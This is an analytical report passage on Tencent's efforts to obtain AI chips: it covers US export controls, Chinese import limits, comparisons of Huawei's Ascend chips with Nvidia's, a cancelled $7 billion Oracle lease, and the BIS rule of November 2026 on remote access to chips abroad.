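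Beijing restricted purchases partly because it wants to build up a domestic chip industry and depend less on a supplier that Washington can cut off. The H20 ban had just shown how quickly that can happen. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, probably strengthened Beijing's resolve when he said in July 2025 that America wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to its technology. Beijing's security concerns continued with the H200. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Beijing worried about hidden vulnerabilities because the chips pass through American territory on their way to China. They are inspected there, a step that made the sales acceptable to Washington. Nobody has published evidence of such a vulnerability, and the wish to protect Chinese chip makers would explain the restrictions without one.

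### What Beijing allowed in 2026

In January 2026 Beijing seemed to relent, approving more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together, according to a news-agency report on LexisNexis. But officials then told companies to pause their orders, and the State Council, China's cabinet, began a review of supply-chain security. As of 11 May, US licence records still listed the chips as "approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been minimal, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China*.

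The technology publication The Information reported in July that Beijing would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference. The first deliveries became public in August. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Tencent and ByteDance had each received about 10,000 H200s.

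Officials wanted the companies to keep the rest of their chips outside the mainland and suggested Hong Kong, which may be the only place that suits both governments. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a Chinese company can apply for case-by-case review there, while Beijing treats it as a separate customs territory. But Hong Kong is short of land for data centres, and 100,000 H200s would need about 140 megawatts of power, including cooling.

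About 600,000 H200s may be waiting in Hong Kong, according to two anonymous sources cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If each chip costs $25,000, which is a guess, 600,000 would cost $15 billion. But Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, Hopper, in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would be around 100,000 chips at the same price, and few had shipped before July. Intermediaries or server makers may have bought many of the chips in other ways, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. Neither report says how many belong to Tencent.

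On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had not included any in its forecast. The statement also covers the H20, which is a Hopper chip. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The table shows where this left Tencent in November 2026.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | US position | Position in China |
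|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | Licence needed, case-by-case review; Nvidia has stopped shipping | Officials have discouraged purchases since August 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Licence needed, case-by-case review; Nvidia has stopped shipping | Import approval needed; about 10,000 delivered to Tencent |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 40,000 | Presumption of denial | No legal supply |

If the chips Tencent leased from Oracle were B200s, American rules kept Tencent from having them in China. If they were in the H100's class, the Chinese government was the bigger obstacle by the time Tencent signed, because BIS had already approved Tencent for 150,000 chips that were at least as fast. None of those chips had been delivered, and Tencent could not know whether any would be.

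### Other ways to get Nvidia chips in China

The unofficial market is no real alternative for a company of Tencent's size. According to the Reuters report on the Hong Kong stock, by the end of October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,000 per chip, while Oracle's price came to $70,000 per chip for five years, including the building and electricity. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Even at these prices, nobody seems to be offering 100,000 chips at once, and a company with Tencent's international business would risk US penalties by buying smuggled ones. No report in this episode accuses Tencent of buying smuggled chips.

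Tencent has also turned to a weaker product that needs no licence, Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation card. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba have together ordered more than 3 million of these cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). They mainly want the cards for inference. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that Chinese orders total more than 6 million, while Nvidia can make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia has told some customers to expect 5% to 10% of what they ordered. If that held for all three companies, they would receive 150,000 to 300,000 cards between them.

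Commercial shipments start only in the first quarter of 2027, so the cards could not have replaced the Oracle lease when Tencent signed it. The orders are still evidence of the shortage, since Chinese companies rejected a card of similar speed, the RTX 6000D, in 2025 because it cost too much for what it could do, according to Kwon. The 3 million figure is probably somewhat inflated, because buyers who expect to receive only a tenth of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need.

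### Tencent's stockpile

Tencent relied on chips it had bought early. In November 2023, a month after BIS extended its controls to the H800, Lau said that Tencent had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China and enough H800s for at least a couple more generations of Hunyuan. Tencent has not said how large this stock was. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tencent ordered about 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, including H20s. If all were H20s, their combined peak speed would equal that of about 34,000 H100s, or about a third of the Oracle lease, assuming Oracle supplied H100s.

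In May 2025, after the H20 ban, Lau said Tencent still had enough chips to train several more generations of models, and would use its chips first where they earned money quickly, as in advertising. In August he said Tencent had enough chips for training and many options for inference. He had an interest in reassuring investors, but the claim about training was plausible. Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a model with 52 billion active parameters that it released in November 2024, on 7 trillion tokens. At about six operations per active parameter per token, that takes 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which 34,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do in about two days.

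By 2026 Tencent needed much more computing power. If it trained Hy4 preview on 30 trillion tokens, that would have taken four times as many operations as training Hunyuan-Large, not counting reinforcement learning and experiments. WorkBuddy, released in March, needed the same chips, particularly the H20s, which were well suited to running it. But Tencent could legally get almost no new Nvidia data-centre chips in China for 16 months, from the H20 ban of April 2025 to the first H200s in August 2026. Chinese chips could fill part of the gap. The Oracle lease dates from near the end of those 16 months.

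The 10,000 H200s that did arrive are useful for training, but their capacity is limited. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take about 25 days to complete the final pre-training run of Hy4 preview. The hypothetical successor with 2 trillion parameters would occupy all of them for more than four months.

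## How far Chinese chips can replace them

Huawei's Ascend line is Tencent's main alternative to Nvidia. Chinese makers supplied about 41% of China's AI servers in 2025, and Huawei supplied nearly half of those, according to 虎嗅网's *燧原科技CEO赵立东，最新表态* (2026). Chinese chips are now good enough to run Tencent's AI products, but training is harder. Tencent would need three or four Ascend chips to replace each H100, and Huawei makes too few of them.

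### The main chips

The table gives each chip's arithmetic speed as a multiple of the H100's. Most of the Huawei figures come from Epoch AI, and the 910C's speed comes from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The power figures are rough and include each chip's share of its server and network.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory, gigabytes | Memory speed, terabytes per second | Link speed, terabytes per second | Power, kilowatts |
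|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | about 180 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 | no reliable figure |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 | no reliable figure |

Huawei's 950DT has better specifications than the H20, which Tencent bought in large numbers. The 950DT's memory is as fast as the H20's, and it calculates more than three times as fast. Its memory speed is also close to the H200's, but it calculates only half as fast as that chip. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, so it was not an option when Tencent signed the Oracle lease.

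Other Chinese makers publish less about their chips. Press reports usually place Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and Baidu's Kunlun P800 near Nvidia's A100, at about a third of the H100's speed. Comparable figures for Hygon's and Enflame's chips are hard to find. Enflame has so far sold mainly inference cards.

### Factory yield

The 950 calculates more slowly than the older 910C because Huawei made its processor smaller. Both chips contain two dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. Huawei cut each die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably to get more working dies out of Chinese factories. Defects fall more or less at random on a silicon wafer, and a larger die is more likely to catch one:

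share of working dies ≈ e^(−defects per square millimetre × area of the die)

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies work for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor. At the same defect rate, about 35% of the 950's dies would work, but only 18% of the 910C's. Huawei would then need about half as much silicon to get the same computing power from the 950 as from the 910C. Actual yields may be higher, since chip makers can often switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest.

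Huawei made many of its 910Cs with wafers from TSMC. It obtained roughly $500 million worth in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US export controls. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chip maker. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

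### Memory

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, limits Huawei's output even more. It consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor, with thousands of short connections between them. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has only begun to produce HBM in volume.

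Huawei therefore split the 950 into two versions. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM, and the 950PR uses a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. The slower memory makes little difference when a model processes a long input, because the chip can handle many tokens each time it fetches the weights, but it makes generating output much slower.

A model with 12 billion active parameters, stored in eight bits each, requires a chip to fetch about 12 gigabytes of weights from memory for each token it generates for a single user. Memory speed therefore limits a 950PR to 133 tokens a second, a 950DT or an H20 to 333, and a B200 to 667. Operators get far more tokens by serving many users with each fetch, but the 950PR remains at a disadvantage. It is better suited to reading input than generating output, and reading is most of what an office agent such as WorkBuddy does.

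### Large clusters and their cost

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips into one system, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips. Based on the speeds in the table, CloudMatrix is about 1.6 times as fast at arithmetic as an NVL72 with B200s, but it needs more than five times as many chips and roughly four times as much electricity.

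It also needs a lot of optical equipment. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* gives 6,912 optical modules across 16 racks, or 18 per chip. These modules use power and sometimes fail. Nvidia's 72 chips fit in one rack, where cheaper copper cables can connect them.

Huawei's next system, planned for the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. In CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack, all chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Epoch AI points out that the larger Huawei system cannot do this, because data between distant chips must pass through shared connections. Each chip can send data into the network at 1 terabyte per second, but the speed between two distant chips may be much lower. Programmers therefore have to arrange the work so that chips that exchange a lot of data are close together.

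More chips also mean more interruptions. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. With three and a half Ascend chips in place of each H100, and the same failure rate per chip, Meta would have had one every 53 minutes. After each interruption, the developer has to restart training from a saved copy and repeat some of the work.

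China has plenty of electricity, so the power use of these clusters is more of an expense than a barrier. The newer chips may also be much more efficient, at least for inference. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) estimates from a model of the hardware that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, and that the 910C uses about three times as much as the 950DT. Cunningham also estimates that the GB300 is about three times as fast as the 950DT at inference, which implies that the 950DT draws about a third as much power.

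### Software

Nvidia's advantage in software comes from CUDA, which developers have used since 2007 to program its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. An AI developer's most important programs divide the calculation among the parts of a chip and keep those parts supplied with data. Programs tuned for an Nvidia chip may run slowly on a Huawei Ascend chip or not at all, so developers have to rewrite and debug them.

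Software can make more difference to speed than a new generation of chips. In a test cited by Epoch AI, each chip in the same Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens a second with one inference program and 9,228 with another. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI called the software for Chinese chips bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring to train on Western chips for at least a few years.

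Chinese chip makers differ on how closely to follow CUDA. Huawei added circuits to the 950 that support CUDA's way of organising work, which should make CUDA programs easier to move to the chip. Enflame decided against compatibility. Its chief executive, Zhao Lidong, argues that a company imitating CUDA must follow every change Nvidia makes and has less freedom to design chips for the newest models. Enflame's approach is easier with a large customer like Tencent, which can adapt its own software.

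Software is now a much smaller problem for inference. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could run it the same day. The research firm TrendForce notes that chips other than Nvidia's had typically taken months to support a new model. Outside developers can use the software too. vLLM is a widely used open-source inference program, and its guide *DeepSeek V4 Flash* explains how to run the smaller V4 model on a single server with eight Ascend chips.

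### Inference on Chinese chips

DeepSeek has provided the best evidence that Chinese chips can serve a popular model. On 1 December 2026 it published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950 chips and said the system was already handling substantial traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Half of the users waited less than 277 milliseconds for the first token, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each user, much faster than people read.

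凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) adds that these were 950DTs and that a fully loaded chip could read 26,030 new tokens a second. DeepSeek also gives a rate of 929,600, which includes cached text, 97.2% of the input. DeepSeek calculates that at its off-peak prices, a fully loaded chip can bring in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour in revenue, before costs. That is 11 times what Tencent was to pay Oracle per chip-hour.

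At these rates, WorkBuddy may need surprisingly few chips. If a Hy model with 12 billion active parameters ran as efficiently as V4.1 Flash, and the same share of its input was cached as DeepSeek's, reading 100 trillion tokens a day would take about 1,200 of the 950DTs. With the 80% cached share assumed earlier for WorkBuddy, it would take about 9,000, or 21,000 to handle peak demand during office hours. Writing tokens would take more chips, and Tencent's larger models would need several times as many. These estimates may also be too low, because DeepSeek chose which two hours of data to publish.

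It is therefore quite believable that WorkBuddy and Tencent's hosted models can run on Chinese chips, as Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said according to 智东西. 卫夕指北 reports that he said a "surprisingly limited" number of these chips could do the work very effectively.

Mitchell did not say how much of the work already ran on Chinese chips. Lau said on the November results call that Tencent expected Chinese suppliers to take part in inference gradually, over the long term, so Tencent probably still ran much of its inference on Nvidia chips at that time. Mitchell was also speaking two days after the new US rule and had a reason to reassure investors. But the figures DeepSeek published two weeks later support the technical part of the claim.

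DeepSeek moved to Chinese chips only recently. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that most of DeepSeek's tokens still came from Western hardware. In April 2026 DeepSeek said it expected to cut the price of its larger V4 model once Huawei made more of its 950 chips, according to Fortune (2026). By then, getting enough chips was apparently a bigger problem for DeepSeek than getting them to work.

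### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have trained large models on Chinese chips, but with mixed results.

| Model | Developer | Chinese chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascend chips | Completed, at about 30% of peak speed |
| R2 | DeepSeek | Ascend chips, number not published | No completed run; DeepSeek returned to Nvidia |
| V4 | DeepSeek | Ascend chips for part of the training | Released in April 2026 |
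| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | More than 50,000, probably Ascend 910Bs | Completed |

The clearest failure is DeepSeek's R2. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, Epoch AI reports. Huawei said its chips had played a part in training V4, but Quartz (2026) notes that outsiders don't know how large a part. DeepSeek may have used them only for fine-tuning or for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference.

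LongCat 2.0 is the strongest evidence that Chinese companies can train large models without Nvidia chips. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active on average. At an estimated six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 1.0 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the earlier estimate for Hy4 preview. If Meituan's account is right, a Chinese company has already completed a run of that size without Nvidia chips.

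The account is plausible, but Meituan did not publish how long the run took or what share of the chips' peak speed it used. Cunningham estimates about 33 days on 50,000 chips, assuming 30% of peak speed. The estimate for Hy4 preview on 100,000 H100s was under three days. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and 950 and points to the older 910B. Meituan also said it never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model, which would be impressive on so many chips. Independent tests put LongCat well below the leading models, although the reason may be its data and design more than the chips.

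Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs in inference and eight to ten in training. The gap is larger in training because training depends more on arithmetic speed and the links between chips.

The GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit calculations, so each H100 would match three or four of Huawei's Ascend chips. For training, the 100,000 chips Tencent leased from Oracle would then have matched 320,000 to 400,000 Ascend chips if they were H100s, or 800,000 to a million if they were B200s.

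Cunningham calculates that 50,000 950DTs could complete a training run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. At the same speed, the hypothetical Hy model with 2 trillion parameters, which requires 4.6 × 10^25 operations, would take about 94 days to train, compared with 13 days on 100,000 H100s. Tencent could wait three months for one final run, but it would also need chips for all the experiments before it.

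Cost also gives Tencent good reason to use Chinese chips for inference and keep its Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the chip in a GB300 system. At those prices, matching one B300 with 950DTs would cost about $60,000 for inference and $160,000 to $200,000 for training.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half will be 950PRs, 430,000 will be 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory, and only about 320,000 will be 950DTs. Together they would match the arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 2026 output would match that of 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the ratio at roughly 25 to one. The estimate of smuggled memory is speculative, but even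 at the high end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would reach only 6% of Nvidia's output.

On paper, the Oracle lease provided computing power equal to 11% of Huawei's 2026 output if the chips were H100s, or 28% if they were B200s. The shares would be higher if measured by training performance, because Ascend chips perform worse in training than their specifications suggest. Huawei also has to supply ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek, the telephone companies and the Chinese state, so Tencent could hardly have bought that many extra chips from it that year at a reasonable price.

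Other makers add less. Cunningham puts Cambricon's 2025 shipments at about 142,000 chips. Developers cannot easily combine chips from different makers in one training run, because the chips use different software, connections and number formats. A mixed collection is more useful for inference and small experiments.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest for AI in China. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% as much as the largest US site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 100,000 chips in the Oracle lease would have given Tencent more computing power than all of Horinger.

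Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the cooling units on and around the buildings. They estimated how much heat these units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They left out one zone with too little cooling for AI chips. The other two zones had four finished buildings with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three seemed to be running, judging by moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower.

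The estimate assumes that each operating building is full of the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened, which gives 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The satellite images cannot show which chips are inside or whether the racks are full, so the 90% range is wide, from the equivalent of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The site could therefore have somewhat more computing power than the Oracle lease.

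Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 170 megawatts for the operating part and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 for computing power equal to one H100. Under the earlier assumptions about the cost of owning chips, an actual H100 and its share of a new data centre would cost about $50,000.

Horinger alone is weak evidence about the whole country, because it had used only about 11% of the 910Cs sold and two other Chinese data centres may be as large. China's chips may be spread over more and smaller sites, which would make it harder to train one model on 100,000 of them.

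### Tencent's Chinese suppliers

Tencent owns a large stake in Enflame, a Chinese chip maker. It led an early funding round in August 2018, joined many later ones, and held 20.26% before Enflame listed in Shanghai on 11 September 2026. Tencent bought another 248 million yuan of shares in the offering, but the new shares diluted its stake to about 18.6%. Enflame's shares opened at 410 yuan, nearly three times the issue price, which made Tencent's holding worth about 33 billion yuan ($4.9 billion).

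Tencent is also Enflame's main customer and accounted for 83.79% of its sales in 2025, but Enflame's revenue that year was only 990 million yuan. Tencent's share was therefore about 830 million yuan ($124 million), or around 1% of Tencent's capital expenditure that year. Enflame's revenue rose to 1.12 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Even if all of it had come from Tencent, it would have been little more than 1% of Tencent's capital expenditure.

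Enflame has shipped 160,000 of its third-generation cards. Its entire revenue since the start of 2023 comes to less than 20,000 yuan ($3,000) per card, about a quarter of the price of an H20. These are evidently small cards for inference. The fourth generation is also meant for training, but the company expected to deliver only small numbers in 2026.

Enflame may struggle to grow quickly. It lost 1.16 billion yuan in 2025, more than its revenue, according to 华尔街见闻's *燧原科技IPO注册生效，腾讯为第一大股东* (2026). It raised 6.1 billion yuan in its IPO, mainly to develop its fifth and sixth generations of chips. Tencent's investment is a sensible way to secure a future supplier, but it did little to replace the Oracle chips in 2026.

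Huawei is probably a larger supplier. The Financial Times reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance together ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950s after DeepSeek released V4, according to *China’s chipmakers rush to embrace DeepSeek’s V4. Which names stand out?* (2026). If they ordered 300,000 and shared them equally, Tencent's 100,000 would equal 50,000 H100s by rated specifications, and perhaps 25,000 to 31,000 in training. Tencent also held 0.72% of another chip maker, Moore Threads, before that company's listing, and has a long-term agreement to buy memory from CXMT.

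### Whether the gap is closing

Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950 in four-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations. But SMIC's processes will improve only slightly, so Huawei must get most of the gain from larger dies or more dies per chip, both of which are harder to make. Nvidia can also use larger dies or more of them, with transistors that are twice as dense.

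The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's. Huawei has no prospect of growing that much, but the council's comparison exaggerates how far behind it is.

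Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Chips are one reason, and another is an American crackdown on training models on the output of rival models.

Cunningham is more optimistic and thinks China is approaching practical self-sufficiency, though with a large loss of efficiency. The evidence for this is mostly what developers have done with the chips. In 2025 DeepSeek could not finish a training run on Ascend chips, but in 2026 Meituan completed one on 50,000 Chinese chips and DeepSeek moved much of its inference to Huawei chips. Huawei also compares better on memory speed than on arithmetic. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, its 950DT offers the same memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

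Both views can be right, because Chinese chips can become good enough for more tasks while Nvidia's improve faster. For inference, Tencent mainly needs chips that serve its users at an acceptable cost, and it can increasingly get them in China. The growing difference in speed hurts Tencent more in training, where it competes with companies that use Nvidia's newest chips.

The supply of Chinese chips may not improve for some time. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output in 2028 would equal about a million H100s, hardly more than in 2026. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, its output would reach the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. The Oracle lease would have run until about 2031, covering the years when Chinese chips are likely to be scarcest.

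## Renting chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

A company can use a chip without owning or importing it. Until November 2026, this let Tencent get around both US export controls and Chinese import restrictions.

### How remote access works

Under the lease, Oracle would have owned the chips and installed them in its own data centres in South-East Asia. To train a model, Tencent's engineers in Shenzhen would have sent a program and its training data to storage in, say, Malaysia. Oracle's software would have assigned servers to the job, and the program would have run for days or weeks while the engineers monitored it and restarted it after faults. They would then have copied the model's weights back to China.

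Such an arrangement moves code, text and a finished model across the border, but no chips. US rules did not stop these transfers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of unpublished models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but the government never enforced it. The rule would not have covered Hy4 preview, because Tencent published the model's weights and probably used less than a tenth of that many operations to train it.

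### Why the lease was legal

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the legal position back to January 2009, when BIS advised that its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided over a network. BIS confirmed this in 2014. On this view, a customer who sends in a job and gets back the result receives no controlled goods, software or technology.

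If Tencent had bought the same chips for a building next to Oracle's, the sale would still have required a licence under the 2023 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement for exporters on 31 May, around the time Tencent seems to have signed the lease.

Leasing still carried some legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for a Chinese company, and that the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Tencent denies any military role, but its place on the Pentagon's list made it a riskier customer than most.

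### Tencent's other chips abroad

Datasection, Tencent's other known supplier of advanced chips abroad, is a Tokyo company that used to specialise in data analysis. In 2025 it announced 5,000 B200s for a site in Osaka and 10,000 B300s for one in Sydney. Tencent took a large part of these 15,000 chips. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had arranged this through an intermediary.

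The B300 is a later version of the B200. It is about as fast in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but it is roughly 50% faster in four-bit arithmetic and has more memory, so the improvement is mostly in inference. If Tencent had all 15,000 chips, they would be as fast in training as about 37,500 H100s. That is more than a third of the training speed of the chips leased from Oracle if those were H100s, and 15% if they were B200s.

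ByteDance and Alibaba also use foreign data centres. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that both were training their newest models in South-East Asia, usually in facilities owned by non-Chinese companies. *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, says both companies have an extensive presence in the region.

### The pressure on Oracle

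The US government persuaded Oracle to give up the lease before the government had a rule against such leases. According to the Financial Times, US officials took their concerns directly to Oracle. Stan notes that the newspaper had reported a day earlier that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their capacity. If that limit applied to a provider's total capacity, the Tencent lease would have been well below it. The limit could have mattered if Nvidia applied it to each site separately, because Tencent might have filled whole buildings.

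Tencent also faced pressure in China. Senior officials from Guangdong, its home province, visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips, according to TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026). This is somewhat at odds with the request from Chinese officials that Tencent keep most of its H200s outside the mainland, which would have let it keep using foreign chips. Provincial and central officials may have wanted different things. Either way, Tencent had less reason to fight for the lease if its provincial government disliked it.

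### What the rule requires

BIS released its rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public is still commenting on it. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, and BIS can then revise the rule.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November 2026 rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but it is unlikely to be the only reason for the rule, which Wiley calls "long-awaited".

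The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

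Under the main requirement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world and also covers customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

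In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS also expects suppliers and data centres to find out who owns or controls their customers. The rule covers indirect access, so Tencent could not avoid it by renting through an intermediary.

The licence requirement depends on a shipment or transfer of chips, and BIS did not make the network connection itself an export. The customer's nationality matters because it determines what the chips are for. Wiley therefore describes the old position on cloud computing as narrower but not entirely gone. BIS may have had a legal reason for this approach. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted whether existing law clearly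 covered it.

The approach could have left a large gap, since a data centre operator might buy chips for American customers and rent them to Tencent a month later. BIS closed the gap by also requiring a licence for such a change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

Weaker chips seem to fall outside the rule, because it covers the classes of advanced chips that BIS already controlled. Tencent could apparently rent any number of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards abroad, as long as they stay outside those classes. The cards would be somewhat useful for inference but would not replace the Oracle chips in training.

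### How small the threshold is

A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in total, where TPP is the measure of speed multiplied by bit length that BIS uses for individual chips. The number of chips that fit under the threshold is therefore:

chips allowed without a licence = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

For the H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, this gives roughly 760 chips.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | 100,000 chips as a multiple of the threshold |
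|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 2,400 | 42 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 760 | 132 |
| B200 | about 40,000 | 300 | 333 |

The Oracle lease would exceed the threshold more than 40 times over even if the chips were A100s, so the uncertainty about which chips Tencent leased doesn't matter here. Datasection's Osaka site, with 5,000 B200s, exceeds the threshold about 17 times over if Tencent uses all of them. The Sydney site would exceed it at least 33 times over.

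Oracle could not easily have stayed under the threshold by spreading the chips across several data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power at "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. A cloud provider's sites often work this way. Even if the sites were not linked, dividing 100,000 H100s among five of them would put 20,000 at each, or 26 times the threshold. Oracle would have needed at least 132 unlinked sites to stay under it.

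The threshold also seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, rather than to each one separately. If ByteDance already rented 500 H100s at a site, Tencent could add only about 260 before the operator needed a licence. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

Seven hundred and sixty H100s are enough for small experiments. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take about 11 months to complete the final pre-training run of Hy4 preview, assuming Tencent used 30 trillion tokens. They could handle inference for about 170,000 of WorkBuddy's 10 million daily users, based on the earlier estimate for Hy4 flash. At Oracle's price, they would cost about $11 million a year, compared with $1.4 billion for the whole lease.

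### The 90-day period for existing services

Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Datasection presumably falls into this group. The rule on Chinese customers makes no exception for Japan or Australia, although both are close US allies.

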